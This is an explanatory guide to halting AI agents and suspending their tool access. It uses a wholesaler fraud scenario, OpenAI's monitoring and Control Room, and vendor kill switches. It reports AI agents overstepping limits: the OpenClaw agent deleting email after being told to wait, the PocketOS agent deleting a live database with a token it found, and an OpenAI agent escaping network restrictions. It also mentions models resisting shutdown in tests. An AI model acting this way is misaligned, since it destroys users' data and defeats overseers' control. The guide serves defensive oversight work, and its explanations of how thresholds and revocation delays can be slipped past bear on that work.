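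The automatic shutdown brings the plant to a safe state, a condition engineers have defined beforehand in which the stopped plant does no harm. The EU AI Act's stop-button rule borrows the phrase, but Perez points out that the Act never defines it. For an AI agent, he adds, whether it is in a safe state depends on which part somebody stopped and what they preserved. Each operator therefore has to write its own definition.

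A stopped system is not necessarily safe. On 5 July 2013 a railway engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure then leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

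The parked train depended on an engine that somebody else had good reason to turn off. Software can have the same weakness. If a hold on payments lasts only while Pickering's laptop stays connected, it ends when she closes the lid for the night.

A safe state for the wholesaler could meet these conditions:

- The model and the agent program are off on every machine, and no script can restart them.
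- The payment software holds the queue and rejects the agent's credentials.
- Nobody can edit suppliers' bank details, and finance checks every recent change before paying anyone.
- A copy of the logs sits on a machine that the agent can't reach.
- The payment software itself stays on, so that finance can pay wages and urgent bills by hand.

The last condition is easy to forget in an emergency. Switching everything off would stop the fraud but also leave the delivery drivers unpaid.

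A safe state also has a time limit. After eight hours, 960 invoices worth £1.44 million are waiting. If each takes a clerk five minutes, ten clerks can only keep up with new arrivals, and the wholesaler bought the agent to avoid employing that many. Finance can pay the most urgent bills first, and most suppliers will tolerate a day or two. A hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients has only minutes, so its safe state, probably a nurse with a paper list, has to be ready before anyone stops the model.

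### Automatic and human triggers

The wholesaler could copy the plant's automatic shutdown. A small program beside the supplier database would count changed account numbers and, if three changed within an hour, halt the model and freeze the queue. Deciding and acting would then take seconds, and the loss would fall to about £4,500, nearly all of it incurred before the program detected the fraud.

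An automatic trigger responds only to what it measures, so a thief who knows the threshold can stay below it. Two false invoices an hour would never set off this trigger and would cost £72,000 a day. A second threshold of five changes in a day would catch that thief after a loss of £7,500. A more patient thief would stay below both thresholds and might go unnoticed until unpaid suppliers phoned.

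Sometimes nobody has installed a sensor. Perez cites the 2004 explosion at Grovepark Mills in Glasgow, where a corroded underground pipe leaked gas into a basement that had no gas detector. Similarly, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that before the attack, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Operators are likely to leave out monitoring where they expect no trouble.

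Attackers may also target the trigger. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The wholesaler's counting program should therefore run on a machine that the agent has no permission to change.

People can notice a danger that nobody thought to measure, such as a supplier's odd tone on the phone. But they are slow, particularly at night, and they can explain an alarm away, as the control-room staff at La Porte did. A sensible compromise is for software to raise the alarm and then stop the system unless a person shows within a short time that the alarm is false.

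OpenAI announced a similar rule on 18 August 2026. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

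OpenAI's rule requires a team that is unsure about an alarm to pause the run. People in that position normally leave the system running, because a needless stop is embarrassing and a needless wait usually goes unnoticed. The rule still relies on people to do the pausing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says the run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time, which sounds more automatic than OpenAI's own wording.

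The two half-hours are too long for the wholesaler, because an hour's loss at £300 a minute comes to £18,000. That is worse than the response that left Pickering ringing round for permission. The wholesaler should keep the default but shorten the deadline. If Pickering has not cleared the alarm within five minutes, the counting program could stop the agent automatically. The loss would then end after 20 minutes, at £6,000, even if she slept through the call.

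Where a pause does little harm, the software can pause the model without waiting for approval. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a monitor that can do this for a model that works on long tasks. The monitor reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it automatically. The user then looks at what happened and may let the model continue.

Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers (running the model to get output), though the figure varies a good deal between workloads. The Next Web notes that the company has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors, so the system's share of that total is unknown. A local operator has the weights and could build similar detectors, but a program that counts changed account numbers costs almost nothing to run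 and is probably enough for paying invoices.

### Why pilots land when the rules tell them not to

Airlines have long had a rule that makes stopping the default, and pilots mostly ignore it. An approach is unstable if the aircraft isn't on the right path, at the right speed and in the right configuration by a set height. Company policy then requires a go-around (an abandoned landing). *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that pilots comply about 3% of the time. Roughly 4% of all approaches are unstable, so about 400 in every 10,000 should end in a go-around, and pilots abandon about 12 of those.

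The project surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why. Pilots had little awareness of the risk and did not think the go-around criteria were realistic. Managers seemed even less interested. Their parallel survey was much shorter, but only 164 people completed it, out of 880 visits.

Some of the pilots who landed were probably right to do so. Go-arounds are also dangerous, and crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis also accept that the existing guidance may call for go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. The 3% figure is therefore a better measure of obedience to the rule than of good judgement. Low obedience is still a serious problem for someone writing a stop rule, because staff who routinely ignore a rule in harmless cases may also ignore it in a dangerous one.

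The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warns that more unstable approaches are ending in a landing. Its data for 2024 and 2025 suggest that continuing an unstable approach makes a mishap 80 to 100 times more likely, most often a hard or late touchdown or a tail strike. That figure doesn't show whether a go-around would have been safer in a particular case. Many of these landings are uneventful, and the regulator worries that crews and airlines take each one as evidence that the margin was acceptable. An engineer who has ignored ten alarms without losing money could easily draw the same conclusion.

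The captain may still decide to land, but the Civil Aviation Authority wants that decision to be based on a specific hazard, such as a fault that makes the go-around more dangerous, and not on schedule pressure. It also wants the pilot monitoring the approach to use a standard call with one expected response. The wholesaler can adopt both ideas. The alarm on Pickering's phone should read "Three account changes in an hour: stop the agent", rather than "Unusual activity". She may leave the agent running only if she can name the reason, such as an entry in finance's list of scheduled changes.

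Blajev and Curtis think automated alerts could be the most effective remedy, because such alerts leave less to the pilot's own view of the risk. They also want managers to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. A company could likewise follow up every alarm that staff overrode, even when nothing went wrong, without punishing them.

### What false alarms cost

People who design stop rules can take the harm of a needless stop too lightly. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, and the department then issued a second order with the same effect. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, drilling permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.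 The spill may have caused some of this, but a stop that broad was bound to hurt firms whose rigs were sound.

OpenAI's caution was also expensive. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and says the new security work caused great expense and delay, but it gave no total. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack alone at between $4 million and $15 million.

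The wholesaler could use a more sensitive trigger that halts the agent after a single changed account number. Detection would then take five minutes instead of 15, saving £3,000 per fraud. But the company sees about two genuine changes a week, so the trigger would also cause about 104 unnecessary freezes a year. At £500 each, these would cost £52,000, so the trigger would pay for itself only if the wholesaler suffered more than 17 such frauds a year.

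Three changes in an hour is a much better threshold for a full halt. If genuine changes arrived at random, at two a week, three would come within the same hour less than once a century. In practice they sometimes arrive together, for instance when two banks merge and several suppliers get new account numbers. Finance usually knows about these changes in advance and can put them on the list that Pickering checks.

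A narrower control makes the sensitive trigger practical. At the first changed account number, the payment software could hold payments to that supplier alone until a clerk calls the supplier on the phone number already on file. In the example, this would take two phone calls a week and catch nearly every false payment. It would miss a forger who invents a new supplier instead of altering an old one, so the company would need a similar check on new suppliers. The halt at the third change would remain as a second layer, in case account numbers change faster than anyone can call the suppliers.

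## Halting the model

Dawn Pickering, the wholesaler's on-call engineer, has at least five ways to follow an instruction to halt the agent, and some would let the fraud continue. They range from cancelling a single reply from the model to stopping every copy the company runs.

### From one request to every copy

| What she stops | What ends | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The reply in progress | The agent program, which may send the request again |
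| One session | One task and its history of messages | Other sessions, queued tasks, anything the task has already started |
| The agent program | New requests to the model and new actions through tools | The inference server, child processes, scheduled jobs |
| One inference server | Output from that machine, for everyone who uses it | The agent program and any other server it can reach |
| Every replica | Output from every copy the company knows about | The agent program, in-flight work, forgotten copies |

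An agent program cancels a request by closing its connection to the inference server. Common servers such as vLLM and Ollama then normally stop generating the reply. But many agent programs treat a broken connection as a network fault and retry a few seconds later, so cancelling a request is mainly useful for stopping a stuck reply.

A session is a series of requests that share one history. If the wholesaler's agent program opens a new session for each invoice, stopping a session prevents at most one payment, and 30 seconds later the program opens another for the next invoice.

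Stopping the agent program is usually the best first move against an agent that is doing damage, because that program carries out the actions. But it may have started other programs, called child processes, and Linux doesn't end these just because the parent program has stopped. A script that the agent launched to email 400 suppliers, for example, may keep sending. An agent with a shell can also schedule a job, which the machine will run at the set time even if the agent program is no longer running. Open sessions and keys can remain valid after the program stops, too.

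Stopping the inference server affects everyone who shares it, so sales staff who use the same model to draft letters would lose it too. The agent program still has the model's last reply, and if that reply contains ten requests to change account numbers, the program can make all ten changes with the server off. Some agent programs also send the request to another model, perhaps one hosted by a provider, when the local server doesn't respond. Pickering should therefore stop the agent program before the inference server.

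A replica is one of several identical copies of a program that share the work. The wholesaler has two inference servers. If either can handle all 120 invoices an hour, halting only one still lets the forger take £300 a minute.

Some commands that sound like a halt don't prevent the model from running again. Ollama's "stop" command, for example, removes a model from memory but leaves the server running, and the server reloads the model when the next request arrives. For the wholesaler's agent, that would be within half a minute.

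### Polite and forced termination

Linux offers two usual ways to end a running program, or process. A polite termination sends the signal SIGTERM, which the program can catch so that it can write its log and close its files before it exits. A forced termination sends SIGKILL, which the program can't catch or ignore. The operating system removes the process, and any data it hadn't yet written to disk is lost.

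Most management software tries the polite signal first, waits for a grace period, and then uses force. These are the defaults in some common software:

| Software | Grace period | If someone kills the process by hand | How to keep it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| systemd 257, which manages services on most Linux servers | 90 seconds | It stays down, unless the service's settings call for a restart | Stop the service through systemd, then disable it |
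| Kubernetes 1.33, which runs programs across groups of machines | 30 seconds | Kubernetes restarts it, usually within seconds | Set the number of replicas to zero |
| Ollama 0.12, with the service settings from its Linux instructions | 90 seconds, from systemd | systemd restarts it after 3 seconds | As for systemd |

Linux distributions change some of these values (Fedora cut the 90 seconds to 45), so an operator should check them on its own machines.

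At £300 a minute, a 90-second grace period could cost the wholesaler £450. That is tolerable but unnecessary, because ten seconds is enough for a program to abandon an invoice and record that it did so. A ten-second grace period would cost at most £50.

The agent program needs code to handle SIGTERM, because without it the program normally stops immediately, in the middle of whatever it was doing. Inside a container (a sealed package in which Kubernetes and similar systems run a program), it may instead keep running, because Linux protects the first process in a container from signals that it has no code to handle. If the agent program is that first process and has no code for SIGTERM, it keeps working after the engineer orders it to stop, until the 30-second grace period runs out.

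Forced termination also has limits. A process waiting for hardware, such as a graphics card that has hung, may not disappear until the wait ends, and sometimes only a reboot or a power cut will clear it. Killing a process by hand also does not end its child processes. By default, systemd ends every process that belongs to the service, but it can't stop a program that the agent started on another machine.

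Forced deletion in Kubernetes is especially misleading. An engineer can delete a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, with an option that skips the grace period. Kubernetes then erases its record of the pod without waiting for the machine to confirm that the containers have stopped. If that machine has lost contact with the rest of the cluster, the agent may keep running there even though the pod no longer appears on the engineer's screen.

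### Software that restarts what somebody stopped

A supervisor is a program that monitors another program and restarts it if it stops unexpectedly. Operators want one so that nobody has to get up at night to restart crashed software. But a supervisor can't distinguish an emergency stop from a crash unless the stop order goes through the supervisor.

Suppose Pickering logs in to the first server at 2.20 a.m., finds the Ollama process and kills it with SIGKILL. Three seconds later systemd starts it again. By then she has moved on to the second server, where the same thing happens, and she goes back to bed with Ollama running on both. If she had stopped the service through systemd, systemd would not have restarted it.

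A stop command lasts only until the machine reboots, when systemd starts every service on its start-up list. Disabling the service takes it off that list but doesn't stop a copy that is already running, so the operator needs both commands. Masking the service is stronger because it prevents anything from starting it. But systemd won't mask a service whose settings file is in the directory for locally installed services, where Ollama's instructions put it. An engineer should deal with this before an emergency by moving the file or changing the instructions.

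In Kubernetes, the supervisor is usually a Deployment, which keeps a given number of replicas running. Deleting one replica makes Kubernetes create another. Setting the number to zero stops them all, and the standard autoscaler, which adds replicas when traffic rises, does not change a Deployment set to zero. Many companies also use a tool that compares the running system with a stored configuration and corrects any difference. If the stored file specifies two replicas, the tool may restore them unless someone changes the file or suspends the tool.

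Colleagues can also undo a halt by mistake. An engineer who arrives at seven and finds the invoice agent down might restart it, trying to help. A message on the login screen of both servers, with Pickering's name and the time of the halt, would prevent this.

### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, published an account of an agent she could not stop by messaging it. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on a Mac mini at home. She had asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. It began clearing the inbox anyway.

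Yue typed "do not do that" and then several stronger messages, but the agent kept deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone, and wrote that she had to run to the computer as if she were defusing a bomb. The agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. By its own output, it had binned or archived hundreds of emails. That is less final than the headlines about a wiped inbox suggest, since most mail services keep binned messages for a while.

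The instruction to wait was part of the conversation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that everything the agent handles, including the emails, goes into that window. When the window fills, the agent program replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which never filled the window.

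Compaction explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after she typed new messages, which were recent and short. In many agent programs, a new message waits until the current run of actions has finished. That may have happened here, but nobody seems to have confirmed it.

Yue could apparently have stopped the agent from the chat. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) quotes a reply on X claiming that the single word "stop" aborts the current task, and that the user must repeat it if several tasks are queued. Commenters told Yue that this command is hard-coded, meaning the agent program itself recognises the word. Her screenshots show sentences that amount to "stop", but never the word alone. PC Gamer found this strange enough to mention the possibility that the whole story is invented. However, Yue called it a rookie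 mistake, and people tend to write in sentences when they panic.

If the commenters are right, the bare word typed into the chat box went to conventional code, which would have cancelled the task, while a sentence typed into the same box went to the model as more text to read, and what happened next depended on the model's response. An operator shouldn't expect anybody to remember that difference in an emergency. Nobody has to if there is a stop button outside the chat that works from a phone and also cancels the queued tasks.

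None of these three reports states whether the model ran on Yue's Mac mini or on a provider's servers, and OpenClaw can work with either. The model's location made no difference to the stop, because the agent program was on the Mac mini and no further request could reach the mailbox without it.

Afterwards the agent apologized and wrote a rule into its memory file requiring it to show the plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that text in this file survives compaction. But the rule is still only text for the model to read, and the model might not follow it when handling the next large inbox. Some commenters suggested using a second OpenClaw to watch the first. This might catch some errors, but if the second agent can only send messages to the first, it has no more power to stop it than Yue did with hers.

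Yue's agent seems to have lost an instruction by accident. In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. The halt should never depend on the model's cooperation. A halt that works on a model that resists will also work on one that has lost an instruction, so an operator doesn't have to settle how likely an invoice agent is to resist.

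### How OpenAI stops a job

The best-documented halt of this kind is OpenAI's Control Room, in which the inference engine (OpenAI's equivalent of an inference server) checks a job's identifier before answering. *Control Room*, the company's announcement of 9 November 2026, describes a system that connects every research workload that uses model output, from training and evaluation to data processing.

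The identifier belongs to the job. A job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs, so shutting down an engine would interrupt unrelated work and might leave the dangerous job running elsewhere. Once Control Room marks a job as stopped, every engine rejects it, whichever model it requests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

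OpenAI put the stop in its inference software rather than in the code that runs each experiment. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that many different teams write the experiment code and change it often, whereas all the research traffic passes through a few uniform paths in the inference software. A check there still works when the experiment's own code is faulty. The wholesaler has one agent program and two servers, so scale is hardly a reason for it to do the same, but it would still benefit from a check that works when the agent program is faulty or someone has tampered with it.

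A stopped job can keep running for up to 35 seconds, until the engines' stored permissions expire. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero. Its summary counts the 35 seconds from a "decision to intervene", but The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes a more exact sentence, in which the count starts when Control Room receives the instruction. The 35 seconds therefore exclude any time between the decision to stop a job and Control Room receiving the instruction.

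That gap can be much longer than 35 seconds. In September 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a weakness in its network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's account: "The run did not stop automatically as expected". Staff were unsure whether they should stop it, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. At the rate of the wholesaler's fraud, a delay that long would cost £45,000.

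Control Room can fix the first of these faults, the automatic stop that didn't work, but a faster switch doesn't help people who don't know whether to use it. Diario TI points out that OpenAI hasn't said it built Control Room because of the September run, although the timing suggests a connection.

All the public evidence for Control Room comes from its owner, OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says it can already quickly take down the models it serves to customers, but Diario TI found no figures for how long that takes. The design is still persuasive because each step is ordinary engineering and a reader can follow why it would work.

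### A smaller version for a local operator

The wholesaler could build the main part of this in a few days by putting a small program, a gateway, between its agents and its two inference servers. Each agent would have an identifier and a secret key, and the gateway would keep a list of the agents allowed to run. Before passing on a request, the gateway would check the list and refuse any agent that someone had removed. The inference servers would accept connections only from the gateway, so agents couldn't bypass it.

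Pickering could then block the invoice agent from using the model while the sales staff kept using it to draft letters. She could do this from her phone, on a page that requires her own login, and one entry would cover both servers. She would still have to stop the agent program afterwards, because the gateway can't cancel tool requests that the program has already received. If the program can fall back to a hosted model, that fallback also has to be removed, or the program will switch to the hosted model when the gateway refuses its requests.

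The wholesaler doesn't need stored permissions. If each invoice takes four requests to the model, the gateway receives 480 an hour, or one every seven and a half seconds, and any computer can check a short list that often. The remaining delay comes from the reply in progress, which can take minutes if it is long and the hardware is modest. When someone removes an agent from the list, the gateway should therefore also close the agent's open connections.

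OpenAI requires an approved safety case for each research job that involves an agent. A safety case is a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. The wholesaler can ask for less, giving an agent an identifier only after someone has written down what it does, which tools it uses and who may halt it. Otherwise the list will soon contain an agent that nobody dares to stop because nobody knows what it is for.

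People will also run models outside the gateway, usually without meaning any harm. OpenAI continuously sweeps for engines started without Control Room or with the check turned off. A small company could scan its network every week for inference servers on their default ports, which are 11434 for Ollama, 8000 for vLLM and 8080 for the server that comes with llama.cpp (another popular program for running models locally). The scan would miss servers on other ports and servers that accept connections only from their own machine, as Ollama does by default. The company would have to look for those on the machines themselves.

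The main drawback is reduced availability, because the gateway should fail closed, as Control Room does. The strongest reason to fail closed is the risk of an attack. If the gateway failed open, a thief who could crash it could remove the means of stopping the agent whenever they chose.

If the gateway works 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year, during which about 1,050 invoices worth £1.6 million arrive and wait. Nearly all of that money goes out later the same day, so the downtime only takes up some staff time and irritates a few suppliers. By comparison, a single fraud of the kind that took Pickering 50 minutes to stop cost £15,000.

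A second gateway would shorten the outages. If the two failed independently, they would be down together for about half a minute a year, though in practice the same faulty update tends to break both. Each stop order would also have to reach both gateways, because the agent program can keep working through a gateway that misses the order. A gateway that loses its connection to the shared list should therefore refuse all requests until it has an up-to-date copy.

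OpenAI made Control Room fail closed in stages. It started with research on the most advanced models and planned to extend the rule to the remaining research jobs within days. The wholesaler would probably do better to start with the letter-drafting tool. If a bug in the new gateway blocks everything, the sales staff will have to write their own letters until someone fixes it, but payments to suppliers will continue.

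## Suspending access to tools

Suspending an agent program's tools is often a better first move than halting the model behind it, because the agent can no longer pay anyone or change a record, but the model can still answer questions. If Gareth Moss, the wholesaler's IT manager, cuts the invoice agent off from payments, the accounts clerks can still ask it which invoices arrived today. If the alarm was false, he can usually restore the tool within minutes. Cancelling the agent's key also blocks anyone who has stolen a copy of it, which halting the model does not do.

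### How much to take away

Moss can choose between four degrees of suspension.

| Degree | What the agent can still do | What can still go wrong | Cost to the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one tool, such as edits to the supplier database | Read invoices and queue payments | It may get the same result through another tool | A clerk makes about two changes a week by hand |
| Allow reading only | Look up invoices and suppliers | It may leak what it reads | Clerks queue every payment |
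| Require approval for each action | Everything, once a person agrees | Staff may approve without looking | At a minute per invoice, two clerks do nothing else |
| Block every tool | Answer from the text it already has | Its answers may be out of date | Clerks queue every payment and look up every record |

A shell can stand in for almost any other tool. If Moss blocks the supplier database tool but leaves the agent a shell on a machine that holds the database password, the agent can still change account numbers by running a command. He should therefore block the shell whenever he blocks any other tool.

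The tool itself has to enforce a read-only limit, for example through a database account without write permission. Telling the model not to write is only an instruction, and an agent can lose an instruction, as Summer Yue's email agent did. Reading can also do harm if the agent has any way to send data out. An agent that fetches web pages can put a supplier's bank details into the address of a page it requests, and the website's owner can then read them in the server's log.

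If every action needs approval, a clerk who sees a new request every 30 seconds will soon stop reading them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. The wholesaler could require approval only for changed account numbers and unusually large payments. The approval screen should show the account number and amount from the request itself, because a summary written by the model might leave out the change.

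### Five steps in order

The wholesaler needs a gateway for tools, like the one between its agents and its inference servers. A tool gateway holds the real credentials, checks each request against a list of what the agent may do, and then makes the call for it. The agent program never sees the credentials. With that in place, Moss can suspend the agent in five steps:

1. Deny the agent's calls at the tool gateway. This takes seconds and covers every tool behind the gateway.
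2. Disable the agent's identity, which is the account it uses to log in to other systems, so that it can't get new credentials.
3. End its open sessions, because many systems check an identity only when a session starts.
4. Revoke its tokens, including the refresh tokens that let a program get new access tokens without logging in again.
5. Replace any key that the agent shares with other software or with people.

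The last four steps deal with credentials that let the agent bypass the gateway, such as a password it found in a file. None of the five steps recalls a payment already in the queue.

An administrator has to disable the agent's identity before revoking anything, or the agent may log in again. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* shows how this can happen in Amazon's cloud, where software often works by temporarily taking on a role, a named set of permissions. An administrator can revoke all of a role's current sessions, and the block also covers sessions that start in roughly the next 30 seconds. It doesn't affect software that takes on the role after that, or anyone with a long-term key.

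Microsoft gives a similar sequence for users of Entra ID, its online identity service: disable the account, revoke its refresh tokens, then disable its registered devices. An administrator can do the first two steps on a web page, which is easier in an emergency than typing commands. Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026) records that Microsoft added the web page instructions to its emergency guide in June. These steps still require the right administrator role, and disabling another administrator's account requires a more powerful one. Moss should check that Dawn Pickering, his deputy for this control, has the necessary roles.

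Shared keys come last because replacing them is slow and disrupts other systems that use them. If the stock system uses the same key as the agent, cancelling that key stops the stock system until somebody gives it the new one. Moss can install the new key before cancelling the old one if he has no reason to suspect theft. If a thief may have the old key, Moss should cancel it immediately, even though the stock system will stop working.

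Revoking an AWS role's sessions cuts off every person and program using the role. If an invoice agent shares a role with the nightly backup, suspending the agent this way also stops the backup. AWS lets an administrator deny a single session, but finding the right one takes time. Giving each agent its own identity and keys avoids most of this problem.

### Why revocation isn't instant

An access token is often a short signed record of who its holder is, what the holder may do and when the permission ends. According to ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), the service that receives such a token checks it locally. If Moss disables the agent at 2 a.m., a service that doesn't check Entra for the change will keep accepting the agent's token until it expires, by default up to an hour after Entra issued it.

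Microsoft's continuous access evaluation is faster: Entra notifies a service to stop accepting an account's tokens. Microsoft aims for near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours because Microsoft relies on the notification to end them early. Changes to group membership may not apply for up to a day, so removing the agent from a group is a poor way to suspend it.

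The fast method of revoking access covers less for software than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only software's requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. The developer has to opt in, and the method doesn't support managed identities, which are accounts that Microsoft's cloud manages for the customer. In September 2026, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* still described it as a capability that some Microsoft 365 services use. An agent's token for any other service will probably work for its full hour.

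Amazon's approach suits an emergency better. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that nobody can revoke temporary credentials after AWS issues them, but that AWS checks their permissions at every request. An administrator can therefore make the credentials useless by removing their permissions, though AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says the change may take a few minutes to work. Otherwise, the credentials expire after 12 hours by default and 36 at most.

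According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes effect in two minutes but can take seven or longer. A change to group membership typically takes several minutes and can take hours, and removing a member is generally slower than adding one.

Systems in the operator's own building can be even slower to cut off access. Many office networks use Windows Active Directory, which gives an account a ticket for each service it connects to. These tickets last 600 minutes by default. Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for service ticket* warns that a disabled account may keep using tickets it already has, and that a connection stays open even after its ticket expires. Keycloak, an identity server that companies can run themselves, has a similar gap. Red Hat, which sells a version of it, notes that signing out every session does not revoke access tokens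 already in use.

The last column below shows the most money the wholesaler's forger could take at £300 a minute if the payment queue relied on that system and nothing else blocked access.

| System and action | How long old access may last | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, change a policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | £600 to £2,100, or more |
| Microsoft Entra, disable an account that has fast revocation | Up to 15 minutes | £4,500 |
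| Microsoft Entra, disable an account that doesn't | Up to 1 hour by default | £18,000 |
| Windows Active Directory, disable an account | Up to 10 hours by default, longer on an open connection | £180,000, or more |
| AWS, leave temporary credentials to expire | Up to 12 hours by default | £216,000 |

These delays are the reason to begin at the tool gateway, which can refuse the next request regardless of its token. If a credential bypasses the gateway, the best place to block the agent is the system that receives the request. In PostgreSQL, a common database, disabling an account's login leaves its open connections working, but revoking its permission to change the supplier table takes effect from the next command, even on those connections.

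The wholesaler could also give the agent tokens that last only ten minutes, which would limit the loss from a stolen token to £3,000. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes for people and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. The case for short lifetimes is stronger for agents, because software can renew a token without interrupting anyone. But if the identity service goes down, the agent stops within ten minutes.

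### Keys on the agent's own machine

An agent on an office computer can often reach credentials that no identity service knows about.

SSH keys are the most awkward. SSH is the usual way to log in to another Linux machine, and each machine keeps a list of the keys it accepts. Moss has to remove the agent's key from the list on every machine that accepts it, then end any open sessions. Deleting the agent's copy of the key is not enough, because another copy may exist or a helper program may still hold the key in memory. He should also look for keys he doesn't recognise, since an agent that could log in to a machine could probably add its own. On most Linux systems, an account with a locked password can still log in with a key, so he needs to set the whole account to expired.

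Some agents use a web browser in which a person has already logged in to a website. The website recognises the browser by a session cookie, a small file that works like a temporary pass. Microsoft says Entra can't directly revoke a cookie that another application issued, so disabling the Entra account may leave the agent logged in to that application. Many websites have a button that signs out every device, and the operator should find it before an emergency.

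Developers also leave keys in settings files, scripts and old backups. An agent that can read the disk can use any of them, including keys unrelated to its job. Free scanners such as Gitleaks search files for text that looks like a key. It makes sense to run one before installing an agent and again every month or so.

The worst arrangement is to run an agent under its user's own account. If the bookkeeper's agent uses her login, it can open everything she can, and its actions look the same as hers in the logs. To suspend it, she would have to lock herself out of her email while trying to warn her clients. She can avoid this by running the agent under a second account on her computer, with access to only one folder.

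### "Kill switches" for sale

Several security companies sell products that they say can do much of this on demand. CrowdStrike says its AI Kill Switch terminates a misbehaving agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access (Cybernews, *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). JetStream Security claims that its product, also called AI Kill Switch, revokes one agent's access and leaves the others running (company announcement in Help Net Security, *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*).

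Neither article includes an independent test of these vendors' claims. A buyer would need to know how long the agent's existing tokens keep working after someone presses the button, and whether the product can find an SSH key in a forgotten file. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

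Sometimes an agent acts too quickly for anyone to stop it. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking and payment software to car-rental firms. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor, so the model was not local. But the credential it used was in a file on the user's machine, where a local agent could have found it just as easily.

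Crane, the company's founder, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know that it could also delete volumes. One request deleted the live data and the backups in nine seconds.

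Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But nobody could have noticed the request, understood it and revoked the token in nine seconds. An automatic trigger that counts deletions would also have failed, because the first deletion did all the damage. A tool gateway wouldn't have helped either if the agent could still find the token on disk and contact Railway directly.

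A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Crane complained that Railway offered only tokens with full power. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists four levels of access, of which this token had the broadest, covering the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. Both agree that the token could do far more than its job required.

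The agent also had written rules against destructive actions. Afterwards it produced a "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of an earlier action is more generated text and may not describe the real cause, so the confession doesn't prove, as Crane claims, that the agent knowingly broke its rules. He more usefully concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the limits have to be built into the tools and tokens.

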